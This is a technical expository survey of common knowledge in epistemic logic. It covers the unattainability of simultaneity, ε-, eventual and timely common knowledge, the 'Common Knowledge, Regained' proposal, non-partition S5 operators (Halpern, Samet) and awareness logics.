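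The general reason is that C_G(A) is self-evident to every member of G, so it is a union of cells of each member's partition. If C_G(A) fails at (r, t) and holds at (r, t + 1), then each member's local state must differ between the two points, so all of them must notice a change between t and t + 1.

Halpern and Moses show that this is impossible when the agents cannot synchronize their clocks perfectly. In the version of Fagin and colleagues, such a system has, for every point (r, t) and every group of two or more, two members i and j and a further point (r′, t′) with

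(r, t) ∼_i (r′, t′) ∼_j (r, t + 1).

These two steps put (r, t) and (r, t + 1) in the same cell of the meet, so the same events are common knowledge at both. Repeating the argument back to time 0 shows that no event can become common knowledge during the run unless it was common knowledge at the start.

Even a nanosecond of uncertainty is enough, and real systems always have some, as do people. The muddy children do not take in their father's words at exactly the same instant, so strictly speaking his announcement never becomes common knowledge. Yet some tasks require common knowledge. Two generals, for example, will win only if they attack together, but they communicate through messengers whom the enemy may capture. Halpern and Moses prove that whenever a correct plan leads to an attack, it is common knowledge that both generals are attacking. If the generals never attack without having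 received a message, and any messenger may fail to arrive, then no correct plan ever leads to an attack, however many messengers get through.

So common knowledge seems both necessary for everyday agreements and unattainable. One response is to measure time more coarsely. If each round of the muddy children puzzle counts as one unit of time, the children hear the father in the same unit and attain common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues consider such a model adequate if the finer one meets the same specification. If each child needs between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what someone has said, the children still give the right answers in the right rounds, so the coarse model is adequate for the puzzle. It would not be if they had to answer at exactly the same instant.

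### Local events and deadlines

The other responses change what we ask of the agents, which requires events that describe actions. An event A is local to agent i if i's local state determines whether A holds. Equivalently, A is self-evident to i, meaning K_i(A) = A. When a protocol fixes what i does in each local state, "i is acting now" is local to i.

Perfect coordination means that the agents' local events are one and the same event, as with the two switches that Ann and Bob must press together or not at all. For looser coordination we need to refer to other times in the same run. Let

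T_ε(A) = {(r, t) : (r, t′) ∈ A for some t′ ≤ t + ε}.

T_ε(A) is the event that A holds at some time, possibly in the past, no later than ε from now. If the tank is full only from minute 10 to minute 12, then T_3 of "the tank is full" holds from minute 7 onwards. The number ε can be negative. For example, T_−4 of the same event holds from minute 14 onwards, when at least four minutes have passed since the tank was first full. T_∞(A) holds throughout a run if A holds at any time in it.

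T_ε is a function from events to events, so we can combine it freely with K_i and intersection. It is also monotone, as are all such combinations, so they have greatest fixed points by the Knaster–Tarski theorem.

### Two weaker kinds of common knowledge

Halpern and Moses weaken "everyone knows" in two ways. E_G^ε(A) holds at a point if some interval of length ε contains the current time and every member of G knows A at some time in that interval. E_G^◇(A) holds if every member knows A at some time in the run. They then define ε-common knowledge and eventual common knowledge of A as the greatest fixed points of

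x = E_G^ε(A ∩ x) and x = E_G^◇(A ∩ x).

In the message example, let ε be one minute. Whenever Ann has sent the message, she knows A and Bob will know A within a minute, so A ⊆ E_G^ε(A). The induction rule holds here for the same reason as before, so A is ε-common knowledge from the moment she sends the message.

These notions correspond to looser kinds of coordination. If several agents always act within ε of one another, then whenever one of them acts, it is ε-common knowledge that at least one is acting. Eventual common knowledge corresponds in the same way to coordination in which, in each run, either all the agents act at some point or none do. A message that is certain to arrive, but with no limit on the delay, is enough for eventual common knowledge but not for ε-common knowledge.

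However, neither is a knowledge operator, because the truth axiom fails. Let ε again be one minute, suppose everyone has an accurate clock that counts whole minutes, and let A be "the number of minutes is even". Any two successive minutes include an even one, at which everyone knows A, so E_G^ε(A) is the set of all points. That set is also the greatest fixed point, so A is ε-common knowledge at every moment. The same is true of "the number of minutes is odd", even though one of the two is always false. We avoid such results if we consider only events that stay true once they are true, and agents who forget nothing.

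### Where repeated application fails

Ordinary common knowledge is the intersection of countably many levels because E_G preserves infinite intersections. The operator T_∞, "at some time", does not preserve them. Let A_n be the event that the time is at least n. Each A_n holds at some time in every run, so every T_∞(A_n) is the set of all points, and so is their intersection. But no time is at least as large as every n, so the intersection of the A_n is empty, and T_∞(∅) = ∅.

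E_G^◇ has the same defect, so eventual common knowledge can fail even when every finite level of it holds. Suppose that messages between Ann and Bob may now get lost and that each acknowledges every message from the other. Let A be the event that Ann has reported a full tank, and consider a run in which every message arrives. After n deliveries, Ann and Bob have n levels of mutual knowledge of A. So for every n, the event obtained by applying E_G^◇ n times to A holds at every time in the run.

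Now suppose that A were also eventual common knowledge in this run.

1. By the fixed-point equation, each of them would know this at some time. By the later of the two times, only finitely many messages have arrived.
2. Whoever sent the last of these messages cannot tell whether it arrived. That person would have the same information, and so the same knowledge, in a run where it and all later messages got lost. By the truth axiom for K_i, A is eventual common knowledge in that run too.
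3. We can repeat this until we reach a run in which no message arrives. There Bob never learns A, which contradicts the equation.

The infinite intersection is therefore too large, and only the fixed point gives the intended event. This problem does not arise for ε-common knowledge when time is discrete. For a finite group, only finitely many choices of interval and of times within it are available at a given point. If every event in a shrinking sequence passes the test, one choice works for infinitely many of them, and therefore for all. Halpern and Moses show that this argument fails in continuous time, because the suitable times can converge to a limit that is not itself suitable.

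### Three robots and a car

Both weaker notions treat all agents alike. Gonczarowski and Moses wanted to cover tasks in which each agent has its own deadlines, and their 2013 paper gives the example of a car wash. Robot L washes the left side of a car in 4 minutes, and robot R washes the right side in 6. Robot D may start drying the car only when both sides are clean, and no more than 5 minutes after the first side is finished, or the water leaves stains.

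Let t_L, t_R and t_D be the times at which the robots start.

- D waits for both washers: t_L + 4 ≤ t_D and t_R + 6 ≤ t_D.
- D is not too late for either side: t_D ≤ t_L + 9 and t_D ≤ t_R + 11.
- Together these limit the washers: t_R + 6 ≤ t_L + 9, so t_R ≤ t_L + 3, and t_L + 4 ≤ t_R + 11, so t_L ≤ t_R + 7.

Each entry in the table is the greatest number of minutes by which the robot in the column may start after the robot in the row. A negative number means the robot in the column must start earlier.

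| | L | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | – | 3 | 9 |
| R | 7 | – | 11 |
| D | −4 | −6 | – |

Let A be the event that the car has arrived, and let x_L, x_R and x_D be the events that the robots may start. When L starts, it must know that the car has arrived, that R will have started no later than 3 minutes from now, and that D will have started no later than 9 minutes from now. The other two robots have similar conditions:

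- x_L = K_L(A ∩ T_3(x_R) ∩ T_9(x_D))
- x_R = K_R(A ∩ T_7(x_L) ∩ T_11(x_D))
- x_D = K_D(A ∩ T_−4(x_L) ∩ T_−6(x_R))

No single event could solve these equations for all three robots, because they start at different times. The right-hand sides define a function from triples of events to triples of events. One triple counts as smaller than another when each of its events is contained in the corresponding event of the other. The triples form a complete lattice under this order, with unions and intersections taken separately in each position. The function is monotone, so it has a greatest fixed point, which Gonczarowski and Moses call timely common knowledge of A.

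To calculate it, we have to specify what the robots can observe. Suppose that each of them notices the car 0, 1 or 2 minutes after it arrives, independently of the others, and that from then on it knows only how long ago it noticed. We start with the triple in which every event is the set of all points, and apply the function repeatedly. At each stage, a robot's event turns out to be that it noticed the car at least a certain number of minutes ago:

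| Application | L's wait | R's wait | D's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

After the first application, each robot only has to know that the car is there. In the second application, D has to be sure that R started at least 6 minutes ago. R may have noticed the car 2 minutes later than D, so D must wait 8 minutes. In the third, L has to be sure that D will start within 9 minutes. D may have noticed the car 2 minutes later than L and would then start 10 minutes after L noticed it, so L must wait 1 minute. The fourth application changes nothing, and because we started from the largest triple, the result is the greatest fixed point.

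R therefore starts as soon as it notices the car, L starts 1 minute after noticing it, and D starts 8 minutes after noticing it. In the tightest case, L notices the car at once and D notices it 2 minutes later. L then finishes at minute 5 and D starts at minute 10, exactly at the limit. The arrival of the car never becomes common knowledge in the ordinary sense, because a robot that noticed it some time ago cannot rule out that another noticed it up to 2 minutes later, that robot could not rule out a further delay of up to 2 minutes for another, and so on.

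### Why the fixed point is necessary and sufficient

Gonczarowski and Moses prove their theorem for any set of agents and any table of such bounds. It has two halves, which are given below for the robots.

**Necessity.** Take any correct solution, and let e_L, e_R and e_D be the events that the robots are starting. Since the solution meets the deadlines and nobody starts before the car arrives, e_L ⊆ A ∩ T_3(e_R) ∩ T_9(e_D). The event e_L is local to L, so applying K_L to both sides leaves the left side unchanged:

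e_L ⊆ K_L(A ∩ T_3(e_R) ∩ T_9(e_D)).

The same holds for R and D. The triple of starting events is therefore contained in the result of applying the function to it, so by the induction rule it is contained in the greatest fixed point. In any solution, then, a robot starts only at points where its own part of timely common knowledge holds.

**Sufficiency.** Suppose each robot starts when its part first holds. By the truth axiom, A, T_3(x_R) and T_9(x_D) hold wherever x_L holds. So if L starts, R and D start within L's deadlines, and the same reasoning applies to the other two robots. All the deadlines are therefore met if any robot starts. Some robot starts whenever the car arrives, provided that at least one robot's part holds at some time in every run with a car.

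The rule is correct, and by the first half, no other solution can have a robot start earlier, provided that starting doesn't change what the robots learn. If there is a run with a car in which no robot's part ever holds, no choice of starting times solves the problem with the information available.

For events that stay true and agents who forget nothing, setting every bound in the table to 0 gives ordinary common knowledge. If the table requires only that the agents act in a fixed order, finitely many levels of nested knowledge are enough. The third agent, for example, must know that the second knows that the first knows that the triggering event has happened.

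A logician could state all this too. The 1990 language of Halpern and Moses, which includes the operator νX, already has symbols for E_G^ε and E_G^◇. Gonczarowski and Moses note that nested fixed points can replace a fixed point of tuples, but they prefer tuples because these are closer to the intuition. As with ordinary common knowledge, using events mainly avoids the work of setting up a formal language, and here it avoids more of that work with each new kind of deadline.

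### Common knowledge without simultaneity

Timely common knowledge is a list of events, one for each agent. In *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023, revised April 2024), Gonczarowski and Moses return to a single event and propose a new definition of common knowledge itself. They start by observing that people behave as if they had common knowledge in many cases that don't meet the old definition. For example, a few seconds into a video call, everyone treats the opening words as common knowledge, although the delays on the line vary.

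Their idea is to consider each agent's knowledge at a moment of that agent's own. Choose for each agent i an event M_i that is local to i, such as "Ann is sending the message" and "Bob is receiving the message". Then define:

- K_i@(A): M_i occurs at some time in the run, and i knows A whenever it occurs.
- E_G@(A): the intersection of K_i@(A) over all i in G.
- C_G@(A): the intersection of E_G@(A), E_G@(E_G@(A)) and so on.

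Each of these holds either throughout a run or nowhere in it. C_G@(A) is the greatest fixed point of x = E_G@(A ∩ x), so the new definition has the same form as the old one. Unlike eventual common knowledge, C_G@(A) can also be obtained by applying E_G@ repeatedly. This works because K_i@ requires i to know A at every occurrence of M_i, not just at some time, and therefore preserves intersections.

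Let A now be the event that Ann sends her message at some time in the run, and suppose again that messages always arrive. Ann knows A when she sends the message, and Bob knows A when he receives it. So A ⊆ E_G@(A), and by the induction rule A ⊆ C_G@(A). Ann as she sends the message and Bob as he receives it therefore have common knowledge that she sends it. The length of the delay doesn't matter. Gonczarowski and Moses give the example of a carrier pigeon that takes between 7 and 8 hours and never gets lost.

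They also show exactly when this works. Suppose A holds throughout every run in which one particular agent's moment occurs. The moments co-occur if every run contains either all of them or none, and this condition is necessary and sufficient for A to be common knowledge in the new sense whenever any of the moments occurs. It replaces the old requirement that everyone's information change at once.

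A weaker definition is useful only if important results still hold under it, and Aumann's agreement theorem does. Suppose Ann and Bob start from the same probabilities and each one's moment occurs at most once in a run. If their probabilities for an event at those moments are common knowledge in the new sense, those probabilities must be equal. The event must be one that holds either throughout a run or not at all. Otherwise, if it rains on Monday but not on Tuesday, Ann could be certain on Monday that it is raining, and Bob could be certain on Tuesday, when her message arrives, that it is not.

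The definition also describes how people should act in some games. Two generals want to attack at sundown if conditions are good, and each must start preparing at least an hour before. Around noon one of them learns about the conditions and sends an emissary, who always arrives but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Ordinary common knowledge does not arise before sundown, but the first general can safely start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the second when the emissary arrives. Gonczarowski and Moses prove a general result for a family of such games in which a failed attack is infinitely bad. In the best equilibrium, each player commits to the attack as soon as that player's part of the new common knowledge holds for some choice of moments. This common knowledge is that conditions are good and that both moments come early enough.

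They present this as a resolution of the paradox, and it does resolve the puzzle about video calls and handshakes, where people don't need to act at the same instant. But C_G@ depends on the moments we choose, so "A is common knowledge" is incomplete until we name them. The new definition also doesn't help if Ann and Bob must press their switches at exactly the same instant, because the argument that they need ordinary common knowledge still stands, and the generals can attack together only because both can see the sun go down.

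Messages that may get lost also remain a problem, because sending and receiving then no longer co-occur. Gonczarowski and Moses regard this limitation as a merit, because the consequences of common knowledge fail in such cases too. Friedenberg and Halpern independently developed a related notion in 2023, in which Ann believes, if and when she acts, that Bob believes, if and when he acts, and so on. Because of the "if", this notion can hold even when a lost message means that one of them never acts.

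## Does the agreement survive outside the standard S5 model?

Even with time in the model, every agent's knowledge came from a partition, and every set of states counted as an event. When every set of states is an event, truth, monotonicity and negative introspection guarantee a partition. If we weaken the axioms or admit fewer sets as events, an operator on events can satisfy the axioms of a modal logic, restated for events, without coming from a partition or any accessibility relation.

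### Weaker axioms and infinitely many facts

Negative introspection is a strong assumption, because someone who has never thought about an event does not know it and may not know that they do not know it. The logic S4 drops this axiom and keeps the rest of S5, including positive introspection. Its theorems are exactly the formulas valid in structures with reflexive and transitive relations, so the logician drops only the requirement that the relations be symmetric.

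We might expect the axioms for events to weaken just as smoothly, but Halpern shows that they do not. His example uses the positive whole numbers, which we can read as the distance d of the water below the rim of a bottomless tank. Let K(A) = A if only finitely many distances lie outside A, and K(A) = ∅ otherwise. An agent with this K can know that d is not 7, but can never know that d is 3. The operator satisfies every S4 axiom in its version for events:

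- **Truth:** K(A) is either A or ∅, and both lie inside A.
- **Intersections:** if A and B each leave out finitely many distances, so does A ∩ B, and K(A) ∩ K(B) and K(A ∩ B) both equal A ∩ B. Otherwise both are empty.
- **Positive introspection:** applying K again changes neither A nor ∅.
- **Knowing S:** no distance lies outside S, so K(S) = S.

Yet no relation produces this operator. Let A_j be the event that d is not j, for j = 2, 3, 4 and so on. When d is 1, the agent knows every A_j. If the knowledge came from a relation, the agent could consider only d = 1 possible, since no other distance belongs to all these events, and would therefore know {1}. But K({1}) is empty. In symbols, ⋂ K(A_j) = {1}, while K(⋂ A_j) = K({1}) = ∅. (Halpern's printed version starts at j = 1, which makes both sides empty.)

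The missing axiom is the rule for intersections of any number of events, K(⋂ A_j) = ⋂ K(A_j). Halpern proves that an operator on all subsets of S comes from a relation exactly when it obeys this rule. To find the relation, let R(s) be the intersection of all the events that the agent knows at s. By the rule, the agent also knows R(s) at s. If R(s) lies inside A, the agent then knows A by monotonicity. Conversely, if the agent knows A, then R(s) lies inside A by definition. The remaining axioms fix the kind of relation:

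| Axioms added to the rule for all intersections | Relation |
|---|---|
| none | any relation |
| truth | reflexive |
| truth and positive introspection | reflexive and transitive |
| positive and negative introspection | transitive and Euclidean |
| truth and both kinds of introspection | equivalence relation |

A relation is Euclidean if, whenever an agent at s considers both t and u possible, the agent at t considers u possible.

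### Why S5 gets the infinite rule for free

None of Aumann's three axioms is about infinite intersections, but together they imply the rule for them through his theorem on partitions. Halpern also gives a direct proof, which makes it easier to see where each axiom is used. An event A is self-evident if K(A) = A.

1. The complement of a self-evident event is self-evident, by negative introspection and truth.
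2. Any union of self-evident events A_j is self-evident. By monotonicity each A_j = K(A_j) lies inside K(⋃ A_j), so the whole union does too, and truth gives the reverse inclusion.
3. Any intersection of self-evident events is self-evident, because it is the complement of a union of complements.
4. Each K(A_j) is self-evident, so ⋂ K(A_j) is as well. By truth it lies inside ⋂ A_j. Applying K to both sides leaves the left side unchanged and gives ⋂ K(A_j) ⊆ K(⋂ A_j). Monotonicity gives the reverse inclusion.

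The agent at the bottomless tank fails at step 1, because the event that d is not 1 is self-evident to this agent but its complement is not.

All three axioms are needed. Suppose we drop truth and let K(A) = S when A leaves out finitely many distances, and K(A) = ∅ otherwise. This operator describes belief and satisfies both positive and negative introspection. At every distance the agent is certain that d is not 1, not 2, not 3 and so on. Any finite number of these beliefs could be true together, but they cannot all be true. To drop monotonicity instead, take states 1, 2 and 3, and let K({1}) = K({2, 3}) = ∅ and K(A) = A for every other event A. Truth and negative introspection hold, but at state 3 the agent knows {3} without knowing {2, 3}.

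The bottomless tank illustrates why the logician does not need an infinite rule for S4. Let the basic sentences be "d is 1", "d is 2" and so on. Every truth set in the tank is then either finite or leaves out only finitely many distances. We can add a state, ∞, at which all the basic sentences are false. Let the agent at distance d consider d and ∞ possible, and at ∞ consider only ∞ possible. This relation is reflexive and transitive, and at every original distance it makes exactly the same formulas true as K does. For example, when d is 1, the agent does not know that d is 1 because the agent cannot rule out ∞.

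We can add states when proving the logician's completeness theorem, because the proof constructs whatever states are needed. The theorem for events is about a set of states fixed in advance, so it requires an axiom that no finite formula can express.

### Why some sets may not count as events

We can instead keep S5 and restrict which sets of states count as events. One reason to do so is that a language with countably many formulas can describe only countably many sets of states. Another is that in probability theory, often only some sets of states are assigned probabilities.

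Suppose we toss a fair coin infinitely often. We would like every set of outcomes to have a probability, with two properties: reversing any one toss should not change a probability, and the probabilities of countably many non-overlapping sets should add up. This is impossible:

1. Put two sequences of tosses in the same group if they differ in only finitely many places, and form a set V by choosing one sequence from each group.
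2. For each finite set of tosses, reverse those tosses in every member of V. This gives countably many copies of V, which do not overlap and together contain every sequence.
3. All the copies have the same probability. If it is 0, the total is 0, and if it is positive, the total is infinite. The total should be 1.

Probabilists therefore assign probabilities only to the members of a restricted family of sets. For Bob to assign a probability to the event that Ann knows A, K_Ann(A) must also belong to that family. So K must map the family to itself, but it need not be defined on other sets.

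### S5 knowledge without a partition

Samet requires only that the family of events contain S and be closed under complements and finite intersections. If the family is finite or contains every subset of S, the S5 axioms still imply that knowledge comes from a partition. His examples show that with other families, the axioms can hold without a partition.

Let the state space S be the set of all integers. The true state is hidden from the agent, who has an endless row of dials. For each integer d ≥ 2, dial d shows the remainder when the true state is divided by d. The integers that give a particular reading on dial d form an arithmetic sequence that runs forever in both directions in steps of d. A set is a dial event if it is empty or a finite union of such sequences. S is a dial event, and so are the complement of any dial event and the intersection of any two.

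Let P be the set of positive integers, and add it to the family. The events are now all the sets of the form

X = (E ∩ P) ∪ (F ∩ (S − P)),

where E and F are dial events. In words, X holds at a positive number if E does, and at any other number if F does. Define K(X) as the largest dial event inside X.

Such a largest event always exists, and it is E ∩ F. Suppose that H is a dial event inside X. The part of H outside F lies inside P, because a number in X that is not in F must be positive. This part is also a dial event, and every nonempty dial event includes negative numbers, so it must be empty. By the same reasoning, the part of H outside E is empty. So H lies inside E ∩ F.

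The S5 axioms hold. K(X) is a subset of X, and K(X ∩ Y) = K(X) ∩ K(Y). The agent knows a dial event whenever it occurs, and the complement of K(X) is a dial event, so negative introspection holds.

Suppose the hidden integer is 5. The agent knows the reading on every dial. No other integer x has all the same readings, because 5 and x differ on dial |x − 5| + 1. If K came from a partition, the cell at 5 would be {5}, and the agent would know that the number is positive. But for P we have E = S and F = ∅, so K(P) = ∅, and the agent never knows that the number is positive.

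No finite number of dials could settle the matter. Dials 2 to 10, for instance, show the same readings at 5 as at −2,515, because the two numbers differ by 2,520, which is divisible by every number from 2 to 10. This agent knows infinitely many facts but draws only the conclusions that follow from finitely many of them.

### Samet's condition for a partition

Samet proves that an S5 operator comes from a partition exactly when, for every state s, any event that overlaps every self-evident event containing s also overlaps the intersection of all those self-evident events.

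The dials violate this at 5. Let A be the event that the number is not positive. Every dial event that contains 5 also contains negative numbers, so A overlaps all of them but not their intersection, {5}. Samet also shows that an S5 operator on a restricted family can be extended to all subsets, with the axioms intact, only if it comes from a partition. The dial reader's knowledge therefore cannot be extended to the missing sets without violating an axiom.

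The families of events used in probability are also closed under countable unions and intersections. If there are only countably many states, this rules out examples like the dials. Each state outside the intersection of the self-evident events containing s is missing from at least one of them, so intersecting countably many of these events is enough to give the whole intersection. The intersection is therefore an event, and Samet shows that K comes from a partition whenever this is true at every state.

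The problem can return with uncountably many states. Suppose an agent sees how each of uncountably many coins landed. Let the self-evident events be those that depend on only countably many of the coins, and let P now be the event that at most countably many coins show heads. If we form the other events and K as before, then by the same argument the family is closed under countable unions, the agent knows how each coin landed, and K(P) is empty.

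### No logic can tell the difference

Samet concludes that no modal logic singles out the partition models in this wider class. By the completeness theorem, every formula valid in all partition models is a theorem of S5. Every theorem of S5 is also valid in the dial model, which is not a partition model, so no list of such formulas can exclude it.

He also proves that for every S5 operator, there is an operator that comes from a partition and satisfies exactly the same equations between events. To construct it for the dials, we replace each integer x with two states, (x, +) and (x, −), where the label is independent of whether x is positive. We then translate the event "E if positive, F if not" into the set of all (x, +) with x in E and all (x, −) with x in F, so P becomes the set of all states labelled +.

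Suppose the agent can read the dials but not the label, so that the cells are the pairs {(x, +), (x, −)}. This partition gives the same K as before for every event. In the state (5, −), the dials read as they do for 5, but "the number is positive" is false. This state plays the same role as ∞ did for the bottomless tank. A logician who reasons with formulas cannot tell whether such a state is present.

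### A computer-checked comparison

Baston and Capretta (2018) also needed the infinite rule. In *The Coinductive Formulation of Common Knowledge*, they used Agda and Coq to compare knowledge operators with equivalence relations, and Baston's thesis builds on that comparison. In addition to the S5 axioms, they had to assume that an agent who knows every event in a collection, even an infinite one, knows whatever those events jointly entail.

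The hypothesis, which they describe as new, is equivalent to the rule Halpern used in 1999. The rule implies the hypothesis, as we saw for Aumann's operators. Conversely, the hypothesis implies that an agent who knows every A_j knows ⋂ A_j. This is one half of Halpern's rule, and monotonicity gives the other half.

When every subset of states counts as an event and the logic is classical, the hypothesis already follows from S5. But Baston and Capretta work in type theory, where a proof is a kind of program and one cannot assume without further argument that every statement is either true or false. Step 3 of Halpern's proof uses that assumption to turn an intersection into the complement of a union.

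Their own comparison needs the assumption at one point. They relate s to t if the agent knows at t everything that the agent knows at s. Baston proves by contradiction that this relation is symmetric. Suppose s is related to t, and the agent knows A at t but not at s. By negative introspection, the agent knows at s that they do not know A. They must then know this at t as well, so by truth they do not know A at t, a contradiction. Since the comparison already uses classical reasoning here, allowing it throughout would make the extra hypothesis a theorem.

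Baston and Capretta also define common knowledge by a rule that refers to itself. To prove that A is common knowledge, one proves that everyone knows A and that "everyone knows A" is common knowledge, so a complete proof is an infinite object. They show that this definition agrees with the one based on chains of steps between states. In their setting, the fixed point, the infinite list and the chains all define the same event, because the operators preserve infinite intersections.

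### Where the endless list is too weak

In *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988), the philosopher and logician Jon Barwise compared three accounts: the endless list, the fixed point, and a shared situation that includes both the fact in question and people's own awareness of that situation. He showed that no two of them are equivalent in general, and judged the fixed point the best analysis of the everyday notion.

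*Common Knowledge: Relating anti-founded situation semantics to modal logic neighbourhood semantics* (Lismont 1995) sets out Barwise's models and translates them into operators on events. A situation is a set of facts, each of which is either basic, such as "Ann has the ace of spades", or of the form "Ann sees situation t". Someone knows A in a situation if they see at least one situation in which A holds. Knowledge of this kind is monotone, but it does not preserve intersections even of two events, because Ann may see one situation in which A holds and another in which B holds, but none in which both do.

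A small model shows what happens to common knowledge. The tank is not full in any of these situations:

- In t₀, nobody sees anything.
- In t₁, Ann and Bob see only t₀. In t₂ they see only t₁, and so on.
- In u, Ann and Bob both see every one of t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on.

Let A be the event that the tank is not full, which here is S. Everyone knows A in every situation except t₀, and everyone knows that everyone knows A in every situation except t₀ and t₁. The nth level of mutual knowledge fails only in t₀ to t_(n−1), so all the finite levels hold together only in u. Nobody sees u, so E_G({u}) is empty, and the greatest fixed point of x = E_G(A ∩ x) is ∅. Fixed-point common knowledge of A therefore fails in u, even though every finite level of mutual knowledge holds there.

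The example depends on Ann and Bob seeing infinitely many situations. If they saw only finitely many, one of those situations would satisfy infinitely many levels of the list, and therefore all of them. Barwise accepts that the assumptions behind the equivalence are "not so implausible" for merely having information in finite situations, but holds that they are false for knowledge.

Barwise represents real common knowledge with a situation c that contains "Ann sees c" and "Bob sees c". Ordinary set theory forbids sets that contain themselves indirectly like this, so he works in Peter Aczel's set theory, which permits them.

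### Counting past infinity

If the endless list falls short of the fixed point, we can go on from where it stops. Lismont gives an example in which the states are the real numbers from −2 to 2 and all agents have the same operator. An agent knows an event that stretches from r to s at the states between two midpoints. One lies halfway from r to the next integer above it, and the other halfway from s to the next integer below it. Starting from S and applying the operator repeatedly gives:

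| Stage | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| 2 | [−1.25, 1.25] |
| 3 | [−1.125, 1.125] |
| all finite stages together | [−1, 1] |
| the next stage | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| all stages of this second series | {0} |
| the next stage | ∅ |

At state 1, everyone knows S to every finite depth, but the intersection of those levels is not a fixed point. Repeatedly applying "everyone knows" takes ω·2 + 1 steps to settle at ∅.

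*Common belief in monotonic epistemic logic* shows that if beliefs are merely monotone, the iterated definition may need transfinite levels, and that with them it agrees with a fixed-point definition. *Iterative and fixed point common belief* (1999) studies provability in a logic with infinitely long formulas. If belief obeys the distribution axiom and its infinite counterpart, common belief is provably equivalent to all the finite levels together. In the merely monotone system, common belief implies every transfinite level, but none of those levels implies it.

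These two results are compatible. In any one model the process must stop, because each stage that changes anything removes a state. But larger models can take more stages, so no single stopping point works for all models. The fixed-point definition doesn't need a stopping point, so it carries over unchanged to monotone operators.

### Agents who lack a concept

All these operators still give the same result for equivalent formulas, because equivalent formulas describe the same event. In the standard model, Bob therefore knows that the drain is either open or not open, even if he has no idea that tanks have drains. Models of awareness add a record of what each agent can think about. *On Translating Epistemic Operators in a Logic of Awareness* (Kubono 2026) compares one such model from logic with one from economics.

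The logical version is called Awareness-Based Indistinguishability Logic (AIL). It gives each agent a set of basic sentences at each state, and this set is the same at every state in a cell. An agent is aware of a formula if the set includes every basic sentence in the formula. The ordinary operator k_i stands for implicit knowledge, which is whatever follows from the agent's information, while explicit knowledge takes awareness into account.

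AIL has a second relation, ≈_i, which links two states if agent i is aware of the same basic sentences at both and each of those sentences has the same truth value at both. To see what it adds, let p be "the tank is not full" and q be "the drain is open", which gives four states. Bob is aware of p but not of q. His only information comes from a lamp that lights up exactly when p and q are both true.

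When the lamp is on, k_Bob p is true. But someone without the concept of a drain could hardly work out what the lamp means. AIL has a further operator for this, which requires a formula to be true at every state reachable by a step of ≈_Bob, then one of ∼_Bob, then another of ≈_Bob. From "not full, open", a step of ≈_Bob leads to "not full, shut". The lamp is off there, so a step of ∼_Bob leads to "full, shut", where p is false. Bob therefore does not know p in this sense.

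Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proposed the economists' version, called HMS after them, in 2006. It still works with events but uses several state spaces, one for each vocabulary. In the example, the vocabularies are the empty one, {p}, {q} and {p, q}, and their spaces have 1, 2, 2 and 4 states. Each state in a richer space has a less detailed version in every poorer one. An event consists of some states in one space together with all their more detailed versions.

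Equivalent formulas can now have different events. The event for p contains "not full" in the space for {p} and the two states in the richest space where the tank is not full. The equivalent formula (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q) mentions q, so its event contains only the two states in the richest space. A function on events can therefore treat the two formulas differently. But equivalent formulas with the same vocabulary still share an event. Here, as in AIL, a mathematician who understands every term in an unproved theorem still counts as knowing it.

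Kubono turns an AIL model into an HMS model by merging the states that agree on a given vocabulary. AIL's three-step operator then becomes ordinary implicit knowledge in the space for the agent's own vocabulary. The theorem does not cover knowledge about knowledge, and it assumes that each agent's awareness is the same at every state and that the known formula contains exactly the basic sentences the agent is aware of.

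The lamp example shows a further restriction. Kubono defines what an agent considers possible in a poorer space by copying it from the richest one. The state "not full" has two detailed versions. In "not full, open" Bob considers only "not full" possible, whereas in "not full, shut" he also considers "full" possible, so the definition assigns two different sets of possibilities to one state. If it always assigns a single set, and any two states of the AIL model differ in some basic sentence, then the three-step operator agrees with k_i on every formula the theorem covers. Kubono concludes that the two frameworks capture different notions of implicit knowledge. The three-step operator and k_i do differ in the lamp example, but the translation does not extend to it.
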